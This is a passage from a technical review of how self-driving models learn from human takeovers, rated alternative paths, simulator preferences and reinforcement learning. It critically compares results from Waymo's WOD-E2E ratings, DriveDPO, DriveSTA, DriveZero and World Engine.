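Ren and colleagues tested the retrained model in closed-loop simulations they reconstructed from other real takeovers. A run succeeded if the model produced valid paths and the car didn't hit a kerb, an obstacle or another road user. The table shows the success rates, with scene counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Before retraining | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
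|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cutting in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation helped overall, so even unedited takeovers were useful. But it lowered success when another vehicle cut in and when the car had to pass an obstacle. Late human corrections could explain this, since both situations call for an early response. However, the declines were small, five scenes out of 245 and one out of 49, and could be due to chance. The new method succeeded in 37 more scenes than direct imitation and did better in every category.

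Large shifts to the corrections seem to have been important. In a separate comparison, a version with only the 0.5-second shift succeeded in 75.25% of scenes, and one with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds succeeded in 75.93%. Adding the 2-second and 2.5-second shifts raised this to 81.48%. The researchers compared these versions on the same scenes they used for the main result. If they used this comparison to choose the final settings, the main result is probably a little too favourable.

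The full method replaced about 34% of the targets in the six seconds before takeovers. When the researchers removed the time limit and the 0.1 margin, the replacement rate rose to 78%, but the success rate fell from 81.39% to 79.36%. The difference is only 12 scenes, and the unrestricted version could also replace targets in ordinary driving, which may have caused part of the drop. Still, replacing more targets didn't help. A scorer trained only to match recorded driving replaced 40% of the targets and had a success rate of 77.16%, so choosing the right targets seems to matter more than how many are replaced.

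The results before retraining also suggest that some takeovers may have been unnecessary. The original model completed 71% of the scenes without a collision, even though each came from a drive in which a person had taken over. But drivers may have good reasons to take over besides preventing a collision, such as a missed turn, and the simulated scenes may not have unfolded exactly as the real ones did.

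The simulated traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the car does, so the tests can produce collisions that real drivers would have prevented by slowing down or making room. The tests could also miss collisions caused by other drivers reacting badly to the car's new behaviour.

Shifting a correction in time can also put it in the wrong place. If a driver turned right at a junction, starting the same turn two seconds earlier may take the car over the kerb. In two of the four examples that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted paths left the drivable area. The method relies on the scorer to reject them.

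### Takeovers by a program

Much other recent research uses a program as the supervisor to avoid the supervising driver's faults. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with access to the exact state of the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a possible collision or its steering differed from the model's by more than a set amount. The researchers then discarded the few cases in which PDM-Lite drove badly.

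The model learned from these takeovers in two stages. It first imitated the program's actions, as in DAgger. It then learned from preference comparisons, which trained it to favour the program's action over its own most likely action. The second stage is useful because imitation makes the right action more likely without specifically suppressing the wrong one.

The driving score combines distance completed with rules broken. After one round, imitation alone raised it from 61.82 to 63.64, preferences alone to 63.44, and the two together to 65.85. With more rounds, the score reached 71.39, and the share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. Improvement stopped after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the original model, which couldn't recognise the state of traffic lights, for instance.

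Ren and colleagues tested a similar preference on their human data by training a scorer to treat the recorded path as the better one in each pair. The resulting model succeeded in 76.31% of scenes, compared with 81.39% for their own method. Assuming that the supervisor is right makes sense when the supervisor is a program that takes over promptly, but less sense when it is a human driver who may take over late.

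*TakeAD* trains its model only on what happens after the takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the second before it. Its model writes a short sentence about what it should do and why, then produces a path based on that sentence. PDM-Lite again acts as the supervisor. Nobody knows exactly how PDM-Lite would have driven in the second before it took over, so for that second the researchers train the model only on the sentence, not the path. A target sentence might tell it to stop now to avoid a collision. Ren and colleagues solve the same problem by constructing a path for the time before the takeover.

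Gao and colleagues then add reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the takeover scenes, with penalties for collisions and for straying from the program's path. After three rounds, the driving score rose from 84.79 to 89.72 on the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, and the average time to collision rose by 11.76%. In the first round, training on the last second before the takeover added 0.46 seconds to the average time to collision but only about half a point to the driving score, which suggests that it mainly made the car leave more room.

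Gao and colleagues also varied the share of training examples that came from takeovers. The model drove best when 20% came from takeovers and the rest from the original data, and worst when all of them came from takeovers. A model trained mostly on corrections has too few examples of normal driving to learn from, and the jerky driving of Spencer and colleagues' small-scale car shows a similar problem.

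Unlike PDM-Lite, a human driver may be distracted or wait to see whether the car will brake by itself, so these results may overstate what the same training would achieve with human takeovers. Two other projects are closer to human supervision. According to Ren and colleagues, CoReVLA collects takeovers from people in a driving simulator. DRARL identifies the likely reason for each takeover before generating similar scenes for training. Knowing the reason could help a developer set aside takeovers in which the car had done nothing wrong.

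## Rating alternatives to the recorded drive

Each recording, with or without a takeover, contains only one course of action, so it can't show whether another would have been better or worse. To compare alternatives, developers can generate several possible paths for the same moment and have people or a simulator score each one.

A developer can use the scores to estimate how good the driver's choice was compared with the alternatives. A model can also train on the scores to learn which paths to avoid, as well as which one the driver took.

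### Waymo's dataset of rare situations

Xu and colleagues at Waymo collected human ratings for WOD-E2E, their public dataset of rare situations. They tested their search method on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Automatic selection reduced these to 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, which leaves roughly 2,100 miles, or 0.03% of the total. (The competition page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, but the mileages support the higher figure.)

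The 0.03% is the share of miles that matched Waymo's criteria. These include detours around roadworks and passing a car with an open door on a narrow street, so the figure isn't a rate of emergencies.

The dataset has 4,021 segments, most of them 20 seconds long: 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Waymo published the ratings for the validation segments and kept those for the test segments hidden, so that it could use them to score competition entries. The raters worked in four steps:

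1. **Choose the moment.** A rater watches the whole video and picks the earliest moment when the critical event is visible to the cameras. The instructions also ask for a moment when the car has already started to respond.
2. **Generate paths.** A prediction model produces up to 64 paths covering the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passes on a varied sample, usually of fewer than 12.
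3. **Pick three.** At least one must be appropriate driving. The other two should represent different behaviour, which may be worse.
4. **Grade them.** Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults at once.

In the scene with the van, a path where the car brakes promptly might score 10. If the car brakes late and nearly hits the van, the path would lose two points for safety and two for reaction time, leaving 6. If the car stops much too early, the path might lose one point for braking and one for efficiency, leaving 8. In every scene, the best path scored at least 6, the lowest score that Waymo considers safe and feasible.

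The first step limits what the ratings can show about drivers who react slowly. If the car has already started to respond at the chosen moment, all three paths share any delay before then. Raters can't give a better grade for braking a second earlier, because none of the paths does so.

### The Rater Feedback Score

A model will rarely output exactly one of the three rated paths. Xu and colleagues therefore give it a share of a nearby path's rating:

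score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m = max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

Here s is the rating of the nearby path. Δ_long and Δ_lat are the distances between the two paths, along and across the direction of travel, and τ_long and τ_lat are the tolerances for those distances. The tolerances are 4 metres along the path and 1 metre across it at three seconds, and 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres at five seconds. These values apply when the rated path starts at 40 km/h or more, and they shrink to half for a car that is barely moving.

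The calculation uses the model's position at three and five seconds, averages the two results, and raises anything below 4 to 4. The benchmark then averages the scores across its 11 categories of situation.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, and a path where it brakes behind the van is rated 9. One model's plan follows the same line but puts the car 3 metres further ahead after three seconds and 6 metres further ahead after five. Both distances are within the tolerance, so the plan scores the full 9.

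Another model's plan brakes later and is 4.4 metres further along after three seconds and 9 metres further along after five. The first distance is 1.1 times the tolerance, which gives a score of 9 × 0.1^0.1 = 7.1. The second is 1.25 times the tolerance, which gives 9 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.1. The plan's score is the average, 6.1.

In this situation, the tolerance is wide enough to cover both a safe stop and a collision. If the rated path stops 5 metres short of the van, the first model's plan would end a metre inside the van and still score 9. Waymo made the tolerance along the path four times as large as in an earlier benchmark because cameras measure distance imprecisely.

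Waymo's two descriptions of the score also differ on which rated path determines it. The paper uses the highest result from the three paths, while the competition page uses the result from the closest path. Suppose the raters had also graded a path that hits the van and given it a 4. A plan identical to that path would score 4 under the competition page's rule but 9 under the paper's, because it is within the tolerance of the better path.

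### How the recorded paths score

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report in *Poutine* that the recorded paths score 8.13 on the validation set. Their model, trained only by imitation at that point, scored 8.12, but the similar scores don't establish that it drives as well as a person.

The recordings mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's software, so 8.13 isn't a score for human drivers alone. The score is also indirect. Raters graded three computer-generated paths, and the recorded path's score depends on how close it came to one of them. A driver who handled the situation well but took a path unlike any of the three would get a 4.

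The sample is also too small for a difference of 0.01 to be meaningful. The validation set has 479 segments with one rated moment each, and Rowe and colleagues used only 63 of them to check a later stage of training.

A model can also score fairly well without camera images. In *MTR-VP*, Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025) replaced their model's camera images with blank ones, leaving it only the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its score on the test set stayed at 7.34, while Waymo's baseline model, which used the cameras, scored 7.53. The blank-image result may be partly due to the choice of moment, since the motion of a car that has already started to brake indicates much of the correct response. The blank-image model scored within a point of the recorded driving, although the two scores come from different sets of scenes.

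Models have improved since then. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the system it proposes has the best published test score, 8.135.

### Displacement error in rare situations

Xu and colleagues compared the Rater Feedback Score with displacement error for 19 competition entries and found only a mild relationship. One model had among the smallest displacement errors but scored much lower than most, while another had a large error and one of the best scores. Bad choices by the recorded drivers don't fully explain the weak relationship, because Waymo measures displacement on the competition's leaderboard from the highest-rated path, not the recorded one.

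In a 2026 supplement, Xu and colleagues tested raters' scores and displacement error in a simulator where other road users could react. They made the car follow the rated paths and checked which one did best on collisions, progress and similar measures. That path had the highest rater score 82% of the time and the lowest displacement error 51% of the time.

This is good evidence that the ratings reflect safety, at least for the paths that people graded. A model's plan usually lies between or beyond those paths, where the score depends on the tolerances.

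In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare each model's plan with the recorded path and decide whether the plan added any threat. They used 151 of the validation scenes, leaving out those whose future was very uncertain and those where the recorded car just held its speed. They then sorted the threats into 32 types based on California's driver handbook.

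| Model | Displacement error over 5 s | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine (a reimplementation) | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA (the researchers' own model) | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The model with the smallest displacement error added threats most often. The differences in error are small, and three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that a smaller average error doesn't guarantee safer plans. For each model, plans further from the recorded path were more likely to add a threat. Direction also matters, since half a metre towards a parked car is worse than half a metre away from it.

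The 65% figure is less serious than it sounds, because about half of Poutine's threats were in a category for low-quality driving, such as unnecessary manoeuvres, and the annotators had instructions to flag any plausible future risk.

The Rater Feedback Score didn't identify safe plans reliably either. Among the highest-scoring tenth of plans, 40% added a threat. In one scene, the recorded car yielded to a cyclist, but the model's plan and a path rated a perfect 10 did not. In another, the recorded car stayed still for the full five seconds, while the model's plan and the top-rated path crept into an intersection with crossing traffic. A third plan headed for the edge of the road during a turn and still scored 10 because it stayed close enough to a good path.

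The first two examples seem to be mistakes by the raters, and the third seems to be a fault in the formula. However, Sun and colleagues assume that the recorded driver was right. A driver who waited at an intersection may have been too cautious, and the raters may have had good reason to prefer moving. The assumption also prevents their test from detecting faults in the recorded driving, because a model that copies a careless manoeuvre adds no threat.

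### Using the ratings as a reward

Rowe and colleagues trained Poutine in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of driving in rare situations from Waymo. It also learned to write short explanations of the driving from examples produced by another AI model.

The second stage used fewer than 500 rated moments. For each one, the model generated eight paths, and each path's Rater Feedback Score was its reward. Training then made the paths with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The model never drove during this stage, unlike in trial-and-error training in simulation.

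The ratings raised Poutine's score on the hidden test set slightly, from 7.91 to 7.99, and the model won first place in Waymo's 2025 competition. The data for the first stage seem to have mattered more, since leaving out the Japanese driving lowered the validation score from 8.12 to 7.95.

Xu and colleagues note that another entry, AutoVLA, used displacement error as its reward and gained less from this kind of training. They attribute the difference mainly to the choice of reward, which is plausible, but the two models also differed in their training data and explanations. A model trained on a score should improve on that score, so the gain is weak evidence of safer driving. Sun and colleagues' reimplementation matched the version of Poutine from before the second stage, so their test doesn't show whether the ratings reduced the added threats.

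### Preference pairs from a simulator

Human ratings are scarce, so other researchers use a simulator to score paths. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this to correct a weakness of imitation. If the van ahead stops hard, squared error gives the same penalty to a plan that ends three metres behind the driver's stopping point, which is safe, and one that ends three metres beyond it, which may hit the van.

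Their model chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 paths, made by grouping similar human paths from the NAVSIM training data. In the first stage, it learns to favour paths that are both close to the recorded one and high-scoring under NAVSIM's rules.

The second stage uses pairs of paths. The researchers draw 1,024 paths from the model's own choices and select the one with the best combined score as the good example. The bad example is the path closest to the human one among those that score below 30 out of 100 on NAVSIM. The model therefore learns from paths that look human but would fail, much as Ren and colleagues treated the stretches before takeovers as negative examples. Training minimises:

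loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(good) / π_ref(good)) − log(π(bad) / π_ref(bad))])

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a path, π_ref is the probability a fixed reference version assigns to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. If the two versions are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Making the good path twice as likely and the bad one half as likely reduces the loss to 0.63.

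This table shows the results on NAVSIM's test set:

| Training signal | Overall score | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human path only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 |
| Simulator's rules only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 |

The rules mostly helped the model stay on the road. But without the human path, it drove more aggressively and did worse at avoiding collisions, so human driving contributed something the rules left out. The choice of bad examples also mattered. When the researchers simply used the lowest-scoring path as the bad example, the model reached 89.3.

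Since the same rules both trained and tested the model, a higher score was likely. Shang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, where the model completed 30.6% of routes successfully, compared with 30.0% for the best of the four older models they compared it with. They didn't run that test on a model trained without the preference pairs, so it can't show whether the pairs helped.

The rules also limit what a model can learn from the pairs. They don't account for traffic lights, so a path that runs a red light without hitting anything can be the good example in a pair.

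### Searching for better paths than the driver's

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, used a simulator to search for alternatives to each recorded path. Their system, DriveSTA, bends the path smoothly so that it ends somewhere else:

new position = recorded position + (6r⁵ − 15r⁴ + 10r³) · u

Here u is the change in the end point, and r runs from 0 at the first recorded position to 1 at the last. If u moves the end point back by 10 metres, the car is 5 metres further back halfway through and 10 metres at the end. This gives a plan in which the car slows down gradually. A sideways u moves the car across the road.

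The system tries at least 3,072 such paths per scene, and up to 32,768 if good ones are hard to find. It simulates each one among the recorded traffic and scores it by NAVSIM's rules. Of the paths Rao and colleagues stored from real scenes, 49% scored 100 and 34% scored zero, so a path near the driver's own could get either a perfect score or none at all.

The researchers then kept up to 32 alternatives per scene that scored at least 95, passed every safety check, and differed from one another. This gave 2.61 million paths across 95,998 scenes. In the other 7,265 scenes they found no acceptable alternative, so they gave the model only the recorded path to copy.

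In 55% of the scenes with alternatives, at least one alternative scored higher than the human driver. When the human path scored below 95, it almost always lost points for progress alone, so the higher-scoring alternatives mostly went further in the same four seconds. The 55% figure therefore doesn't mean that the drivers were unsafe in half the scenes.

DriveSTA uses the alternatives to train two parts of the model. The part that proposes paths learns to match different proposals to different good alternatives instead of averaging them. The part that chooses between proposals learns from both good and failed paths. A second stage refines the proposals and scores them again.

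With extra synthetic scenes, the model scored 95.6 on NAVSIM's test set, above the human drivers' 94.8. Its lead came from progress (93.4), but it fell short of the drivers' perfect marks for avoiding collisions (99.3), staying on the road (99.1) and time to collision (97.4).

The alternatives accounted for a modest part of the result. Adding them as targets, with nothing else changed, raised the score from 93.8 to 94.4. Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result on the test benchmark, so some of that gain could be luck.

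DriveSTA was also tested in closed loop across 345 episodes in a simulator called HUGSIM. The score combines the share of the route completed with the quality of the driving. Among models trained on the standard data, DriveSTA averaged 44.0 and the next best averaged 39.4. With extra data, its lead almost disappeared (46.7 against 46.6). In HUGSIM's "extreme" episodes, the version trained on standard data scored 25.3, while one rival scored 32.5. The second stage of training raised DriveSTA's average considerably but slightly lowered its score in those episodes. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem to extend to the most difficult driving.

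One reason could be that every alternative is a smooth variation on what the driver did. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts the range of manoeuvres. If a driver braked behind the van, the search might find earlier braking or a gentle move to one side, but probably not a sharp swerve followed by a return to the lane.

### When the scores are wrong

Waymo's raters watch the whole 20-second scene, so they know what happened after the moment they are rating. This helps them check whether a path would have come too close to another vehicle. But the driver had to choose a path without that information, and a model has to as well.

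Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and one in 20 such pedestrians steps into the road. A rater who sees that this pedestrian stayed there might take a point off a path that slows down, because the braking was unnecessary. If the pedestrian steps out, the path that slows down gets 10 and the path that holds its speed gets 0.

Over 20 such scenes, slowing down averages 9.05 points and holding speed averages 9.5. A model trained to get the highest ratings would learn to hold its speed, and would hit one pedestrian in 20. With these invented numbers, it would hold its speed whenever the chance of the pedestrian stepping out was below one in 11. A rater who saw only the video up to the moment of decision would have no reason to deduct the point for slowing.

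Waymo's selection of scenes may push the ratings the other way, making caution look more useful than it is in ordinary traffic. Its search favours situations that became critical, so it probably leaves out most of the pedestrians who stayed at the kerb. Hindsight can also make a normal reaction look slow, because a rater who knows that a scooter rider is about to fall will notice the first wobble. Waymo could measure these effects by hiding the rest of the video from half of the raters.

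Raters also disagree. In Sun and colleagues' study, three researchers gave overlapping answers about 79% of the time, with an agreement score of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. Their mistakes included missing a small move towards traffic cones and taking a two-way road for a one-way road. Adding examples to the instructions helped, but it also trains people to share the researchers' idea of danger. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* also warns that preference labels depend on the raters' instructions and how the scenario is presented.

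*DriveJudge* (2026) found that an earlier dataset of driving preferences contained many pairs of paths that were about equally good. Making raters choose between such paths adds noise, and a model trained on their choices learns distinctions that don't exist. *DriveJudge* removed these pairs. Waymo's raters can avoid the problem by giving two paths the same grade.

A simulator applies its rules consistently, but hindsight affects its ratings too. NAVSIM and DriveSTA replay recorded traffic, so a path that cuts in front of a car on a side road is not penalized if that car happened to stop in the recording. A simulator can also detect collisions only with labelled objects. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds on the road, which has no clear outline to label.

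Searching through more paths makes a simulator's mistakes more harmful. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,072 paths for a scene are dangerous, and the simulator wrongly passes 1% of them. Ten dangerous paths could then be candidates for the 32 places in the training set. They may even be more likely to be selected than safe paths, because cutting in front of another car usually makes more progress than waiting.

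## Training beyond what humans demonstrated

Searching for alternatives to a recorded path produces only variations on what somebody drove, in traffic that follows the recording. A model can practise a much wider range of emergencies by driving through them in simulation, where it can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. This is reinforcement learning, and it repeats four steps:

1. Make a dangerous scene, either by altering a recording or by inventing one.
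2. Let the model drive through it many times, with some random variation in its actions.
3. Score each attempt, for example with a penalty for a collision and credit for progress.
4. Adjust the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely, then return to the first step.

Suppose the model is eight metres behind the van at 50 km/h when the van brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the model brakes equally hard after 0.3 seconds, it stops about four metres behind the van. If it waits a second, it hits the van. Training makes the quicker response more likely, even if every recorded driver waited a second. If the simulated drive starts well before the van brakes, the model can also learn to drop back.

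### Imitation with a penalty for crashing

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an early large-scale test by Waymo and Google, combined this kind of practice with behaviour cloning. They used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their training maximises the sum of two terms:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

In the first term, R is the reward at each moment and γ makes later rewards count for less. The second term is the behaviour-cloning objective, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the model in situations like those in the recordings, while the reward dominates in unfamiliar ones.

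The reward is zero for most driving. A penalty applies when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and it grows as the distance shrinks. Following the van at eight metres therefore incurs no penalty unless it later leads to a close call, so the model's everyday following distance still comes largely from the human drivers.

Lu and colleagues ranked scenes by difficulty, using a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash. The four models in this table trained on the hardest tenth of the training scenes. The table gives the share of test scenes in which the car collided or left the road.

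| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

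(Closed-loop imitation here is a version of GAIL, which trains the model as it drives in simulation.)

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combined method, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

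The combined method also covered 12% less distance than the human drivers. The reward did not include progress, and a car that moves less has fewer chances to hit anything. This probably also explains the 71% for reinforcement learning alone. In a separate experiment, adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without many more failures, but a large one made the driving less safe.

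Replayed traffic probably made the combined method look worse than it was. In 15 of the 40 failures the researchers examined, another vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where it had been in the recording. A real driver might have braked. Such collisions accounted for only 6 of 40 failures for closed-loop imitation, which kept closer to the recordings.

### A teacher that learns without human paths

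DriveZero, which Wang and others at the carmaker Xiaomi published in September 2026, drops the imitation term. A "teacher" network first learns to drive in simulation, where it receives a map, the state of the traffic lights and the exact positions of nearby road users. A second network, which receives only camera images and basic information about the car's motion and route, then learns to copy the teacher's driving.

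The teacher starts by behaving randomly. Each simulated drive begins from one of 922,703 recorded scenes and lasts up to 22 seconds. 96 processors run 196,608 drives at once, so the teacher can accumulate some 330 years of driving in about 21 hours of training.

The simulator also makes emergencies more common. It marks about 3% of the vehicles ahead of the car as candidates for sudden braking. Every 0.2 seconds, each candidate has a 5% chance of braking to a stop at up to 10 metres per second squared, so a candidate brakes after four seconds on average.

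The reward at each step is:

r = h + (1 − d) · (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

Here the penalty h is 1 for a new collision, while for leaving the road it starts at 2 and is adjusted for speed. The variable d is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise. The bonus g is 0.5 when the car first reaches its goal. Each q is a score from 0 to 1 for lane crossing, lane centring, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision or speeding. The number 110 is the number of steps in a full drive.

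Multiplying the six scores prevents the car from making up for speeding with a smooth ride. If two of the scores fall to a half, the car earns a quarter of the credit for that step.

### The comparison with replayed human driving

Wang tested the teacher on three sets of 15-second scenes from nuPlan, the recordings that NAVSIM also uses. The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, safety, rule compliance and comfort. In these tests, the teacher could also consider 64 possible next actions, simulate one second of driving after each, and replace its usual choice if another had a clearly higher predicted reward. This search raised its average score from 93.01 to 93.57.

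The average covers two kinds of traffic. In one, other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the other, a simple car-following rule controls most vehicles, so they react to the self-driving car.

| Test set | Human, replayed traffic | Teacher, replayed traffic | Human, reactive traffic | Teacher, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118 scenes) | 93.53 | 95.54 | 80.32 | 94.53 |
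| Test14-hard (272) | 85.96 | 91.13 | 68.80 | 89.15 |
| Test14-random (261) | 94.03 | 95.93 | 75.86 | 95.12 |

The teacher beat the human driving in all six comparisons, but its large leads in reactive traffic are weak evidence about human skill. In those tests, the other vehicles can depart from the recording, but the human driver's path is replayed unchanged. If a simulated car slows down earlier than the real one did, the replayed human may hit it from behind, which a real driver would try to avoid.

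The comparison is fairer in replayed traffic, where the teacher outscores the human drivers by 1.9 to 5.2 points. Some of this lead may come from progress rather than safety, and the teacher's training reward overlaps with the test score. Annotation errors could also have lowered the human score, as they did in NAVSIM before its scenes were filtered.

The camera network scored 95.3 on NAVSIM after training with extra synthetic scenes, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8. Its lead, like DriveSTA's, came from progress (92.5), but it was slightly worse than the drivers at avoiding collisions (99.2).

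Wang also trained a smaller version of this network on different paths to find out how much the teacher contributed. The network scored 93.92 when trained on human paths and 93.61 when trained on the teacher's. Training on the teacher's paths beat training on human paths only when the teacher drove towards several different goals from each recorded scene, which raised the score to 94.41. The extra variety therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the teacher drove better than humans, though differences this small could partly be due to chance.

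Xiaomi has also retrained the teacher on the company's own recordings, put it on a small fleet of real cars, and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. Wang doesn't report the mileage or the number of interventions, so the demonstration is weak evidence of safety.

### Practising on a model's own failures

A developer can improve a model already trained by imitation instead of starting again. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this stage post-training and defines its aim as better closed-loop driving rather than a closer fit to recordings.

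Li, Chen and colleagues, from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, describe such a system in *World Engine* (2026). It works in four stages:

1. The imitation-trained model plans a path for each recorded scene. The researchers keep the scenes in which that path hits something or leaves the road.
2. They rebuild those scenes in three dimensions from the camera and laser recordings. The simulator can then produce realistic images from positions that the recording car never reached.
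3. A model of traffic behaviour generates new movements for the other road users, such as a sudden cut-in. One scene can lead to hundreds of variations.
4. The driving model practises in these scenes, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress. A penalty keeps it close to the original model, and some of the training still uses ordinary recordings so that it doesn't forget how to drive normally.

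On nuPlan's rare scenes, doubling the recorded driving helped less than this practice did. Li and colleagues also applied it to a production driver-assistance system that had been trained on over 80,000 hours of recordings. Across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, collisions fell by up to 45.5%.

The retrained system drove about 200 kilometres in a road test without anyone having to take over. The result is encouraging, but the distance is short. A system that needed a takeover every 67 kilometres on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing the test without one. Serious crashes are much rarer than takeovers, so a test this short can't measure how often they would happen.

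### Making dangerous scenes

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that collecting more ordinary driving data is an inefficient way to learn about danger, because traffic can vary in a huge number of ways and very few of the combinations are dangerous.

Altering recordings of human driving produces many more dangerous scenes for training. *RiskStage* (2026) tested three driving models on original scenes and on a test set in which most scenes had dangerous variants. The models' collision rates over three seconds were 1.7% to 2.2% on the originals and 19.1% to 21.4% on the altered set. Training on altered scenes reduced collisions on the altered set and could also reduce them on the originals. These results come from open-loop tests, which are a weaker guide to real driving than closed-loop tests.

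*Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field* (Du, 2022) uses a model of how drivers perceive risk. Each simulated driver perceives risk in a zone along the path ahead and adjusts speed to keep the total risk below a threshold. A few settings make the driver cautious or aggressive. With five drivers around the car, each either cautious or aggressive, there are 32 combinations, and a search finds the one that leads to the closest encounters and most accidents.

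Du also used the risk model to change the speeds in human demonstrations while keeping their paths. A planner could then learn, for example, to take the same turn more cautiously. Retraining made the planner safer in both recorded and generated scenes. But the simulated drivers also kept to their recorded paths, so this method can't produce a new swerve or cut-in.

Developers can also train a "world model", a network that generates video of what happens after each action. These videos may understate danger, because recorded emergencies usually end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that such a network learns what follows a dangerous situation only from encounters that people survived. If a driving model brakes late behind the van, the generated video might show it stopping just in time, and the score would then reward late braking. *ReSim*, by Yang,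 Chitta and colleagues, likewise reports that world models trained on expert driving represent hazardous behaviour poorly.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* addresses that bias with a network designed to predict safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either. The paper uses real sensor recordings of staged pedestrian crossings to test how well the network guides a car's choice of action.

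*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions and more completed scenes after reinforcement learning inside a world model. The tests used separate scenes but also took place in simulation. If the training and test simulations misrepresented what causes a crash in the same way, the results wouldn't reveal the error.

### Near misses in simulation

A model that practises in simulation produces its own near misses. *Self-driving cars* (2026), a July announcement from University of Michigan Engineering, describes research on training with these as well as crashes. Henry Liu, director of the university's Mcity test track, describes a "seesaw problem" in which developers train a model to fix one fault and a related or entirely new one appears later. His team found that training with both crashes and near misses worked better than concentrating on crashes.

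In one team's simulated tests, near misses were a thousand times as common as crashes, so training only on crashes would ignore almost all the safety-critical events. A near miss also includes a manoeuvre that worked. If a car hits a van in one attempt but stops short in another because it braked half a second earlier, comparing the two shows how much that half second matters.

The team reports a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance at Mcity. The announcement doesn't define the measure or give the number of tests, so the figure is hard to compare with World Engine's 45.5%. If the figure means 90% fewer crashes, a car that had crashed in ten of 100 staged tests would now crash in one.

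*Nature Communications* published the research earlier in 2026. The paper is probably "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning", for which the Michigan Traffic Lab released software in 2024. The subject matches, but the announcement doesn't give the paper's title.

### Simulated people who don't behave like people

A model trained in simulation with unrealistic road users may learn responses that fail on a real street. For instance, if simulated drivers always brake when the car cuts in, reinforcement learning will favour cutting in.

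In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the other road users more varied by having language models control them. Each simulated person or driver receives a role, such as retrieving an object from the road, and chooses what to do next. They placed these characters in more than 230 scenes. The best of eight planners scored 0.651 out of 1 in the scenes that tested for collisions. PDM-Closed, which scores about 93 out of 100 on nuPlan's largest test set, scored 0.644 there.

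The simulated people weren't entirely realistic either. They moved at an average of 2.04 metres per second, about twice the speed of people in the nuPlan recordings, though their roles may have required more movement. Simulating live reactions took a lot of computation, so the collision tests replayed movements that the language models had generated in advance. The simulated people therefore couldn't respond to the car.

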